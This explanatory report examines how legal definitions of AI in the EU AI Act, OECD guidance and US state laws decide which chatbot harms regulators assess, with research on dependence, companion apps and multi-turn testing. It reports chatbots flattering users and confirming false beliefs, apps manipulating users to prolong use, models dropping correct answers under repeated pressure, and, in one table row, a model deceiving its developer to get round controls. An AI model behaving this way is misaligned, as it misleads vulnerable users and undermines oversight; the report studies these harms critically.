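# How Legal Definitions of AI Systems, Models, Agents and Chatbots Decide Which Risks Regulators Assess

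## From a legal definition to a risk assessment

The definition of AI in a law determines which systems, companies and uses the law covers. A company whose product falls outside the definition has no duties under that law, even if the product harms people. Congress first defined AI in a US statute in 2018, in a defence authorisation act. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft legislation, traces nearly every definition now in use to four sources: that defence act, a 2019 recommendation of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), a 2019 US bill on automated decisions, and the EU AI Act's wording on general-purpose AI. Drafters often copy the wording whole, along with assumptions that suited another law. They then adjust its scope with related terms such as "developer", "high-risk system" or "consequential decision"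 (a decision that affects someone's access to things like a job, housing or credit). According to the handbook, these terms often matter as much as the definition of AI itself.

### The chain, and where a harm can drop out

Several more steps separate the definition from an actual risk assessment, and a harm can be overlooked at each one. For example, a hypothetical meal-planning chatbot might encourage a user to eat a little less each week for three months, until she has an eating disorder, even though no single reply would alarm a reader.

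The first step is to establish whether a system falls within the law's scope. Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, describe the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system as mainly jurisdictional, since it sets out what the regulator covers without identifying the problems to look for. If a statute covered only software that makes decisions about people, the meal planner would fall outside its scope because it only offers suggestions, and nobody would have to examine it.

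The law assigns each system within its scope to a category. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) separates two uses of "risk" in regulation: as the reason for having rules at all, and as a scale that sets how strict the rules are. Categories apply that scale. The EU Act, for instance, bans some practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems and few on the rest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly specified categories can cause a system to be classed as low risk, and that companies may game the thresholds. The provider of the meal planner (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) might, for example, sell it as a lifestyle product. Something similar already happens with apps sold as companions, which regulators often treat as "general wellness apps", a label that presumes low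 risk and brings little oversight, according to *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026).

The category then determines which duties apply. For high-risk systems, Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, lists continuing risk management, testing before launch, event logs and human oversight among the EU Act's requirements. For an ordinary chatbot, the main duty may be a notice that the user is talking to a machine. The meal planner's provider can comply in full by displaying that notice, without assessing any risks. Tomić and Štimac similarly worry that the Act's focus on high-risk uses may leave problems in everyday consumer products without enough regulation.

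A provider that has to assess risks still needs to know which ones. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) states that no one can calculate risk until someone has defined the risks that matter. Legislators do this with a list, a general phrase such as "health, safety and fundamental rights", or a defined term, and the same term can mean different things in different laws. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) compares three meanings of "systemic risk". Financial regulation has a precise technical definition. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, has an open list of risk types and no definition. The AI Act ties the term to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. If the meal planner's provider must look for discrimination and data leaks, it can do so thoroughly and honestly without learning how much its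 users eat.

The last step concerns evidence. The provider measures the harms on the list, and the reporting rules determine who sees the results. Even if "harm to health" is on the list, a provider that tests replies one at a time will pass every one of them. The provider keeps the conversation logs and the user's doctor knows about the weight loss, but the regulator hears of it only if somebody connects the logs to the weight loss.

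*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this split "detection asymmetry". The paper sets out a framework of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and applies it to ten incidents. It finds that developers hold nearly all the early signs of trouble and have the least incentive to report them, while those who could judge the harm never see what caused it. One of the ten incidents was a pattern of psychological harm among chatbot users. It reached escalation only because the framework grouped interactions that each fell below the threshold. It still scored no higher than level 3 of 5 in any category of harm, because the severity scales had no good description of distress or emotional dependence. The test was small, and the researchers scored the incidents by their own judgement, but the mechanism is plausible.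 It also works in the other direction, since Gomez and colleagues treat data as the basis for definitions. A harm that the law does not name goes unrecorded, which leaves legislators with little evidence when they write the next definition.

### Ways to draw the boundary

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2021) proposes that lawmakers define their subject by technical approach, application and capability. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions by five mechanisms, including numerical thresholds, context of use, the type of content produced and formal designation by an authority. Existing laws and proposals set their scope in at least seven ways, which drafters often combine.

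| Boundary | What puts a system inside | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | How engineers built it | Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards | Schuett |
| Capability | What it can do, or a proxy for that | EU AI Act: a presumption of systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | Schwab and colleagues |
| Intended purpose | The use the provider specifies | EU AI Act: systems intended for recruitment or credit scoring | Weitzel |
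| Observed behaviour | What it does in operation | California's SB 53: a model deceives its developer to get round controls, which triggers a report | Gomez and colleagues |
| Deployment context | Where it runs, and for whom | EU AI Act: a ban on tracking emotions at school or work | Weitzel |
| Scale | How many people it reaches | EU Digital Services Act: 45 million users a month | Cavello and colleagues |
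| Effect on people | What its output changes in someone's life | US Algorithmic Accountability bill: systems that make or shape important decisions | Cavello and colleagues |

Of these boundaries, a regulator can establish technique, capability and stated purpose before release, but behaviour in long use, number of users and effect on people become clear only later. The provider writes the stated purpose, which weakens it as a boundary. Ziosi and colleagues argue that risk managers must consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and they report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

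The choice of boundary also shapes enforcement. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States and China, and divided bans into three types. A ban on a capability implies testing in advance, a ban on a use implies policing what people do, and a ban on an outcome implies incident reports and liability. Bans on uses outnumber bans on capabilities by nearly four to one, so the researchers conclude that "enforcement waits on harm". This slightly overstates the point, because a regulator can act against a forbidden use as soon as it starts. But someone has to notice the use first, and nobody will have tested for it before release.

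### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A legal definition of AI can be over-inclusive, covering systems that the legislator had no reason to regulate, or under-inclusive, leaving out systems that cause the problem the law is meant to address. Weitzel surveyed 100 AI policies from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would classify a dollar-store calculator as AI. Thirty-two of the policies did not define AI.

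An overly broad definition causes practical problems. O'Shaughnessy (2022) describes how New York City set up a task force in 2017 to address the city's use of "automated decision systems". One city agency objected that the term might cover formulas in spreadsheets. After eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to deciding which systems should be subject to oversight. A definition can also be too narrow. Weitzel imagines a rule on abusive images that defines AI by the image-generating method common in 2018. The rule would have missed most image generators by 2024, because they used a different method.

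Which error is worse depends on the field. Weitzel would accept an over-inclusive definition for autonomous weapons, where a loophole could be deadly, and an under-inclusive one for telemarketing, where a few unwanted calls do less harm than burdening every app developer. This is sensible, but Weitzel measures both errors by the power of the system, which is the wrong measure for some harms. Weitzel faults definitions based on human-likeness because they would cover ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that imitated a therapist by picking out keywords. ELIZA's whole script fitted on a page and a half, yet the program persuaded many users that it was intelligent, including some who knew it was a program, so a legislator worried about emotional dependence would want a definition that covers it.

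### Specific terms for specific risks

If the right width for a definition depends on the harm, one remedy is to stop writing laws about "AI" in general. Williams and Winters (2025) make this case in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, written for two US advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America. They list some two dozen technologies that people call AI, including companion chatbots, résumé scanners, rent-setting algorithms, licence plate readers and iris scans. They point out that nobody applies the same rules to children's bicycles and commercial airplanes, though both are vehicles. They argue that lawmakers should start from a harm, say exactly which technology or setting produces it, and write the rule for that. They recommend a criminal ban on making or sharing sexual deepfakes, a requirement that developers of automated decision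 systems test for accuracy and bias before sale or use, and a ban on chatbots conducting therapy or doing other work that requires a licence.

Their argument is partly political. They say that when every bill is about "AI", each one becomes a vote on technological progress, and the confusion benefits companies that prefer to regulate themselves. Schuett had earlier reached a similar conclusion by setting out requirements for a good legal definition and finding that existing definitions of AI fail the most important ones.

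The argument works best for harms that people already recognise. Each of the three rules addresses a known injury with an obvious source. A harm that builds up slowly, across many uses of one product, may have no recognised injury or obvious source when the law is drafted. Narrow terms also leave gaps between them. Eom and colleagues argue that companion apps fall into such a gap because they affect mental health without being medical devices, foster dependency as social media can without being social media, and fit product rules poorly although customers buy them by subscription. Products with no fixed use are even harder to cover because, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, they do not fit easily into any one category.

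### Four bodies of law, before and after harm

Four bodies of law bear on these products. The EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages, is a single regulation for all sectors. Its duties increase with the risk category, and general-purpose models have a separate set. US states have passed narrower laws. California has one on the most advanced models and another on companion chatbots, while Utah has one on "mental health chatbots". Chinese regulators issue separate measures for different kinds of online service, such as recommendation algorithms, generative AI and, more recently, human-like interaction services, which simulate a person and keep up an emotional exchange with the user. Consumer-protection law predates all of these and does not depend on an AI category. It forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and the related law of product liability holds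 companies liable for unsafe goods.

They also differ in timing. Advance assessment obliges a company to examine risks before or during deployment, while liability and enforcement after the fact begin once something has gone wrong. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends rules that apply before harm occurs, partly because it is unclear how tort law, the law of compensation for injury, applies to AI companions, though it acknowledges that lawsuits have already had some effect. One advantage of liability is that an injured person can sue over a harm that no legislator foresaw, but someone must first be injured, realise it and prove the cause. Proof is especially hard for gradual harms because, as Gomez and colleagues note, no one can point to a single exchange without which the harm would not have happened.

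The two approaches overlap in practice. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU must reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act does not define the word, and Weitzel expects people to judge what is acceptable after some harm has occurred. Incident reporting falls between the two approaches. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), most policy definitions of an AI incident, including the EU Act's, require harm that has already happened. A report therefore usually follows one injury and can at best help prevent the next.

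### Three test cases

This section compares these laws by applying them to the same three invented cases. Each case runs for weeks or months because attachment and reliance take time to develop. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) cites long-term studies in which relationships with companion chatbots grew gradually, as users settled into routines and built up shared experiences. Cases A and B differ in what the company sells. Eom and colleagues observe that on some platforms the relationship is the product, while on others people use a general tool for companionship.

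In Case A, an adult talks every day for six months with a general assistant, a chatbot like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that its provider offers for almost any purpose. The assistant's memory carries details from one conversation into the next. The user begins with practical questions, moves on to personal ones, and comes to depend on the conversations. The user also forms a false belief, which the assistant repeatedly confirms.

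In Case B, a 15-year-old uses an app that its provider sells as a virtual partner. The app plays a consistent character, and the exchanges are emotional from the start.

In Case C, an adult gives a personal AI agent access to an email account and a bank account. The agent, a system that takes actions through software with little human direction, runs for several weeks. At first it sorts messages and reminds the user of bills. Later it answers messages and pays bills. By the end it makes choices that the user used to make, and the user no longer reviews them.

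## Harms that build up over long use of a chatbot

The eating disorder in the meal-planner example is an extended-interaction harm, meaning one that builds up over many exchanges with an AI system and may not be visible in any single output. Such harms take at least five forms: emotional dependence on the chatbot, withdrawal from other people, confirmation of false beliefs, manipulation that prolongs use, and safeguards or judgement that weaken as a conversation gets longer. Weakening safeguards are strictly a fault in the product, but they allow other harms to occur.

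Whether long use of a chatbot is harmful depends on how it affects the user. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* counts a companion as harmful if people end up worse off than they would be without it, or with a more responsibly designed version. Under the second comparison, someone can benefit from a chatbot overall and still be harmed by one feature, such as a character that acts hurt whenever they log off. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, also distinguish overreliance, a way of using a chatbot, from the harm that may follow. They say reliance becomes overreliance when it turns compulsive, crowds out other sources of support or reduces a person's ability to decide for themselves. A widower who enjoys talking to a chatbot every evening and still sees his friends would not be overreliant by this definition.

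### Emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people

Dependence on a chatbot may start with its language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest that people perceive a mind behind fluent text much as they see faces in clouds, and that knowing the speaker is a computer may not stop them. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, describe users who start with a task such as homework help and gradually begin to share their feelings in the same chat, because it never closes and the replies are nearly always cooperative. Case A follows this route. For companion apps, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* adds that the relationship has no natural end and that the character can seem to need the user. It presents these links as hypotheses for others to test.

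Long use of a chatbot could also lead people to withdraw from others. A chatbot is always available and asks for nothing in return, so Ghosh and colleagues expect users to find it harder to keep up human relationships, which take patience and involve disagreement. Loneliness could also come first, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested some of this in a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to type to ChatGPT, to talk with it in a version that had a neutral voice, or to talk with one that had a more expressive voice. The subject was also randomly assigned, and was either anything the person liked, a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful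 for) or a set impersonal one (such as how history shaped modern technology). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran the trial jointly with MIT. The researchers registered their research questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

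Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less in contact with other people. This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but let people choose how long to talk. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start but could not adjust for everything that happened during the month. Someone whose relationship broke up in week two, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. Across the whole sample, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

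The comparisons between randomly assigned groups gave less alarming results. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and those who used the expressive voice were the least dependent. These advantages disappeared among heavy users. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but also less dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. The adjustment for time makes these results harder to interpret, because the voice itself changed how long people talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Still, the results give little support to the assumption that emotional conversation makes people dependent.

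The trial provides less evidence about Case B, or about six months of use. Its participants were 40 years old on average and used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot. They also started with little dependence, scoring 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5 after the first week.

Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated to researchers by 110 adults who had chosen to use Replika or Character.AI. The study excluded conversations that were only role-play. Annotators checked the users' messages for 14 signs of overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They found at least one sign of overreliance in 63% of the conversations and harm linked to the chatbot in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. Most of the harm was negative emotions and dependency, and there was one instance of divorce.

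The 63% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The most widespread sign was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion; one user, for example, asked about its "life as a spy". Only about a tenth of users' messages contained any sign, and five conversations accounted for 61% of those messages. Among the 63 users whose files had usable timestamps, the median history covered about two and a half hours, although the average was 92 days. The study therefore suggests that overreliance is intense in a small group of users, but it doesn't show how overreliance develops in most users.

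Benefit and harm also occurred together. One woman told her companion that it had helped keep her alive, and later felt guilty for not spending enough time with it. Another user became distressed after her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she could not afford one. An annotator who read only the chatbot's messages would probably have approved of that advice.

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used far more data, but of a weaker kind. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 interactions between people and AI companions. They inferred benefits, harms and six signs of behavioural addiction, such as anxiety after quitting and failed attempts to stop, from the wording of the posts. Users described slightly more benefits (11,245) than harms (10,852). AI romantic partners were often associated with strong attachment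 (15%), while disruption of daily life was more common with AI "coaches" (25%) and "guardians" (19%).

Nobody diagnosed these users, and people tend to post when something striking has happened. A Replika community supplied 62% of the posts, and the researchers kept only popular posts from the Character.AI community. The result for coaches nevertheless fits the trial's result for impersonal topics, and both suggest that a chatbot used for practical help can become a problem even without romance.

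### Confirmation of false beliefs

Chatbots tend to be "sycophantic", meaning that they flatter users and agree with them. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates questions for Congress, published a *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health. According to this short briefing, general-purpose chatbots tend to reinforce a user's perspective instead of challenging it, and no single setting turns this off. Training may be part of the cause, because developers reward models for answers that people rate highly, and people like agreement.

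Over months this could produce a loop. The user in Case A mentions a suspicion, the assistant replies that it is understandable, and the user returns with more confidence and more detail. If the assistant's memory has stored the suspicion as a fact about the user's life, the next conversation starts from that assumption. The loop can continue even if each reply goes only slightly further than the last.

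The evidence that this harms people is thinner than the evidence on dependence. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* says only that chatbots may have caused "AI psychosis" in a small number of cases. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) reports that an audit of 810 chatbot conversations found that the systems frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities. That finding concerns how chatbots behave. To learn what happens to users' beliefs, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot. Case reports cannot show whether chatbots cause delusions, because someone who is already developing one may seek out a chatbot that agrees.

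### Judgement and safeguards that weaken

A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that a model's judgement can weaken as a conversation continues. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical multiple-choice questions in two formats. In one, the model received all the options at once. In the other, it chose between the right answer and one wrong answer, then received the remaining wrong answers one at a time and could switch at each turn. On each of three question sets, at least 14 of the 17 models did worse in the step-by-step format.

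Part of the explanation is that the researchers counted a question as failed once the model had switched to a wrong answer, so small risks at each turn added up. A model with a 5% chance of switching at each turn, independently of the others, would look reliable in a one-turn test, which it would pass 95% of the time. But it would hold its position through 20 turns only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

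The models did worse when every option was wrong and they had to keep rejecting them all. On one set of clinical cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 percentage points when defending a right answer, but 29.5 points when defending "none of the above". When models abandoned "none of the above", they accepted right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate. This resembles Case A, where the assistant may have to reject one version of a false belief after another.

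The comparison is causal because only the presentation of the questions changed. But it involved only a few turns of exam-style questions, and GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. It also did not test crisis safeguards, such as referring a suicidal user to a helpline. GAO reports that some developers added such protections after people who used chatbots harmed themselves, and that experts warn some of these protections may not work.

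### Manipulation that prolongs use

Companies that earn money from subscriptions or in-app purchases have a reason to keep users talking. They can do this by training the model to maximise engagement in conversation, or through the app around it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the app in five popular companion products: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script in each one, from creating an account to buying and cancelling a subscription, and checked how the app behaved after 4 and 25 hours without use. Annotators then looked for "dark patterns", which are interface designs that steer users' choices, or manipulate the information they receive, to benefit the company at their expense.

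All five apps used substantial dark patterns to increase use or spending. The annotators counted 87 cases in which an app gave misleading information, or hid or delayed information the user needed. HiWaifu shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters each time the user closes a chat. Linky sets daily tasks and offers slot-machine games. Replika's character keeps a diary, which adds to the impression that it carries on with its life while the app is closed.

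For Case B, this is good evidence of what the app may do to keep a 15-year-old from leaving. It does not show how much longer anyone stays as a result, or whether they are worse off. The researchers also sent only a few messages to each character, so their evaluation cannot show how the conversation would change over several months.

### What tests of single replies miss

Most safety tests give a model one prompt and judge one reply. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes one such test, in which 16 physicians reviewed 888 answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. They rated 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe. This method works well for detecting bad medical advice, because a physician can find the error in a single answer.

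Testing replies one at a time does not suit dependence, for the same reason that the meal planner would pass such a test. If a user says every week that she has cancelled dinner with a friend, and the chatbot always replies that it is glad to keep her company, the replies may be helping her to withdraw, even though a tester would be right to pass each one. Nguyen and colleagues make this point about response-level tests in general. Test prompts also don't involve a real user's friendships, so even a perfect record of replies would not show how the chatbot affects a user's life.

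Evaluating whole conversations would help, and Nguyen and colleagues show that software can do some of this evaluation. Openly available language models satisfactorily detected 12 of the researchers' 14 signs of overreliance. The two they failed on were users saying they no longer needed to talk to other people and users returning compulsively to the chatbot, which are among the signs a regulator would most want to find. These signs were also the rarest, with five instances of the first and one of the second, too few to judge the models reliably. The researchers also tested the models on samples in which one message in five contained the sign. The signs are much rarer in ordinary use, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the messages flagged.

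This monitoring also requires a company to analyse its users' most private conversations. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on local machines to avoid sending the transcripts to outside companies. Even a full transcript contains only what the user chose to type.

### Why a statute has trouble describing these harms

Legislators usually attach duties to a type of system, so they need to know which types produce these harms. Ghosh and colleagues map nine kinds of harm onto five classes of system, based on their own judgement rather than measurements. Four of the nine harms are closely related to long use.

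| Harm | AI in general | Language models | Chatbots of any kind | Chatbots built on language models | Task-specific AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational and social harm | Largely not applicable | Partial | Partial | Strong | Largely not applicable |
| Reduced agency and autonomy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Largely not applicable |
| Handing over thinking, and losing skills | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
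| False or invented information | Partial | Strong | Largely not applicable | Strong | Partial |

Chatbots built on language models are the only class strongly linked to all nine harms, and the only class strongly linked to relational harm. If this is right, someone drafting a law for AI in general has little reason to think of relational harm, and someone testing a language model without its chat interface will see only part of that harm. But the mapping has no separate column for companion apps or agents, so it cannot distinguish Case A from Case B. Case C fits best in the row on handing over thinking, because its user gradually stops making decisions.

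Even a statute that covers the right type of system needs something specific to prohibit or measure. A legislator can ban instructions for self-harm, and a regulator can check a reply against the ban. No similar test exists for a hundred reassuring replies, because whether they do harm depends on who receives them and what else is going on in that person's life.

Users also often decide the purpose of the conversation. Wei (2025) testified to a US House committee that many people use general-purpose chatbots for therapy, companionship or romance, although developers did not design them primarily for emotional support. Estimates vary with the question asked. Nguyen and colleagues cite US surveys in which 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, while according to the National Academy of Medicine, 22% of adults have sought mental health advice from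 one. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 sought such advice in 2025, according to GAO. A provider could accurately describe its product as a general assistant and still have millions of users like the one in Case A.

Because these harms develop gradually, it is hard to say when a duty should begin. When someone uses AI to make a decision, researchers can call it overreliance if the person accepts a wrong answer. Emotional support has no wrong answer of that kind, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a threshold based on intensity would require someone to decide how much support is too much. Sometimes the dependence becomes obvious only when the product is no longer available. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on users of the companion app Soulmate, some of whom reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems when it shut down.

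Causation is the hardest of these problems because the people most at risk were often lonely or unwell before they started using chatbots. SmarterArticles reports that an August 2026 review of 119 papers catalogued 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots but found that the frequency and effects of sycophancy remain unclear. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst who advises Congress, also notes that much of the evidence comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. Better trials are possible for adults. For Case B, the most direct trial would randomly assign 15-year-olds to spend months with a virtual partner, which an ethics board would be unlikely to allow. Researchers could instead ask teenagers who already have a virtual partner to stop using it, but they would then measure the effect of losing a companion along with the effect of having had one.

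## "AI system": the definition that opens the EU AI Act and many US laws

The EU AI Act covers a chatbot only if it is an "AI system", apart from the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and adds conditions about independence, goals and effects. The definition has applied since February 2025, when the Act's bans also took effect. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide it into seven elements.

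| Element | Words in Article 3(1) | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | Almost nothing: even a biological computer counts if it can compute |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | Systems that people operate by hand at every step |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Almost nothing, because nobody has to have written the objective down |
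| Inference | "infers [...] how to generate outputs" | Software that only carries out rules people wrote |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Very little |
| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Systems with no effect on anything around them |

The fourth element, a system's objectives, matters for chatbots. According to the European Commission, implicit objectives can arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment. If training has taught a chatbot to agree with its users, agreement could be an implicit objective even if no developer specified it. The Commission also separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose, so the Act's definition allows for a chatbot that pursues something other than what its provider sells it for. However, the Act's high-risk category relies heavily on the intended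 purpose.

### Why inference does most of the work

Most of these elements also fit ordinary software. A spreadsheet runs on a machine, calculates without help and can produce a forecast that changes what a company does. Inference separates AI from such software, and the European Commission calls it an "indispensable condition".

Inference usually means working out an answer from an input, as a chatbot does with a question. The Commission also includes the earlier stage when developers build the system. It accepts two kinds of techniques. In machine learning, the system finds patterns in data. For example, people label emails as spam or not spam, and training produces a filter whose rules nobody wrote. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, experts encode facts and rules, and the software combines them to reach conclusions about new situations. A filter that only blocks emails containing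 a word on a list uses neither technique.

The guidelines exclude four groups of systems because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output:

- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions, as when a database lists last month's customers or a dashboard charts sales.
- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good enough solution without learning from data. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula.
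- Simple prediction includes forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. The Commission excludes such systems even if they technically use machine learning, because a basic statistical rule would perform as well.
- Some systems only speed up established mathematical methods, such as a model that approximates the behaviour of clouds within a conventional weather simulation.

The Commission suggests that many years of established use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. Length of use is a poor guide to risk, as ELIZA's effect on its users shows.

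### The unclear line between basic and complex rules

The legal blog Data Protection Report criticised a draft of the guidelines for lacking an obvious logic. It read the draft as excluding "basic" rules and including complex ones, with no clear line between them, even if people wrote both. The problem starts in the Act's explanatory preamble, where Recital 12 excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons" but includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge, although people write the rules for those too.

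The final guidelines did not solve this. The European Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but elsewhere mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. In its chess example, the Commission excludes a program that works much like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves and scoring positions. But the OECD, which supplied the definition, uses Deep Blue as an example of an AI system capable of very complex reasoning.

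Lenders and insurers have long used logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating probabilities, to judge applicants. Data Protection Report pointed out that the draft appeared to exclude this method, which could take many credit-scoring tools out of the Act, and the final text keeps the same wording. The age of the method makes no difference to an applicant who is refused a loan.

The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Reed Smith complains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* that they lack the practical "grip" companies need to assess their own systems with legal certainty. The guidelines may still shape enforcement. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, refers providers to them in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*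 for deciding whether a product is an AI system.

Data Protection Report advises companies to ask first whether the Act bans or specifically regulates what a tool does, and to examine the definition only if the answer is yes. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise spend weeks deciding whether its software infers and then find that the Act imposes no duties on it anyway.

### How the wording travelled from the OECD to US states

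The OECD's 2019 definition covered systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for "human-defined objectives". Congress adopted most of this wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, policymakers wanted to be sure their definitions covered software that writes text and makes images. The OECD's 2023 revision added "content" to the list of outputs, replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" and made "infers" the main verb.

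The EU Act follows the 2023 version almost word for word. Colorado's 2024 AI act and California's 2025 law on companion chatbots used close variants. The federal statute still has the older wording. Nathan Walker, in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, argues that this wording probably covers generative AI, but recommends adding "generate" so that nobody can claim otherwise.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a kind of AI system, and it borrows a definition of AI as something that can "infer from the input it receives". As a side effect, a virtual partner that only recited fixed lines would probably fall outside the law, even if its users became deeply attached to it.

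In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 act with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), whose duties begin in January 2027. The National Law Review notes that the new law does not use the term "artificial intelligence". It covers technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" for decisions about individuals. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, point out that this definition does not require inference, so a program that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range would be covered.

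Suppose a landlord's software rejects every applicant who earns less than three times the rent. A person wrote the rule, and the software only applies it. As Marmor and colleagues read the definitions, the new one would cover this software but the 2024 one would not.

But the new Colorado law also narrows its basic definition by excluding chatbots and other technology that answers consumers' questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language. The exclusion applies only if nobody markets, configures or intends the technology for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids using its content for them. The 2024 act had a similar exception, but applied it when deciding which systems were high-risk. A general assistant that counted as an AI system in Colorado in 2024 can therefore fall outside the new law's definition, even though that definition covers the landlord's simple income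 check.

### A scripted therapy bot and a chatbot with memory

A therapy bot that matches keywords to replies written in advance by a psychologist is probably not an AI system in the EU. For example, if a user types "I can't sleep", the bot recognises the word "sleep" and sends a breathing exercise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude "rule-based quick message answers" from the definition. The bot's provider would therefore not have to meet the Act's duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

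Experts disagree about whether such a program infers. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell argues that rule-based systems like ELIZA do not infer in either the everyday or the technical sense. She considers the OECD's wording flawed because it leaves them out. In the same handbook, Rumman Chowdhury reads nearly identical wording in Colorado's 2024 act as covering rule-based systems that can draw inferences.

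The bot's design could also change whether it counts as an AI system. If the psychologist encoded facts about insomnia and anxiety, and the software combined them with a user's answers to reach a conclusion, the bot would resemble the medical expert systems that the Commission includes in the definition. The two bots could send a user the same messages, with the same effect on her, but only one would be an AI system.

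A therapy chatbot built on a language model clearly meets the definition. The European Commission lists language models that learn to predict the next piece of a sentence as an example of machine learning, and the text they write is "content", one of the outputs the definition covers. The Commission's transparency guidelines also name chatbots and AI companions.

Suppose this chatbot has stored notes about one user for six months. In a typical design, the underlying model stays the same and the software adds relevant notes to each new prompt. If the user repeats a question from the first day, she may get a very different reply. The Commission describes adaptiveness as self-learning that changes a system's behaviour during use, and lawyers could argue about whether stored notes qualify. Either way, the chatbot is an AI system under the Act from the first day, because the definition makes adaptiveness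 optional.

### Systems that change after their assessment

Memory affects whether an earlier assessment still holds. If a provider tested the chatbot before release, the results may not describe the chatbot after six months of use by one person. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats this as a version of the old philosophical problem of when a thing that changes over time remains the same thing.

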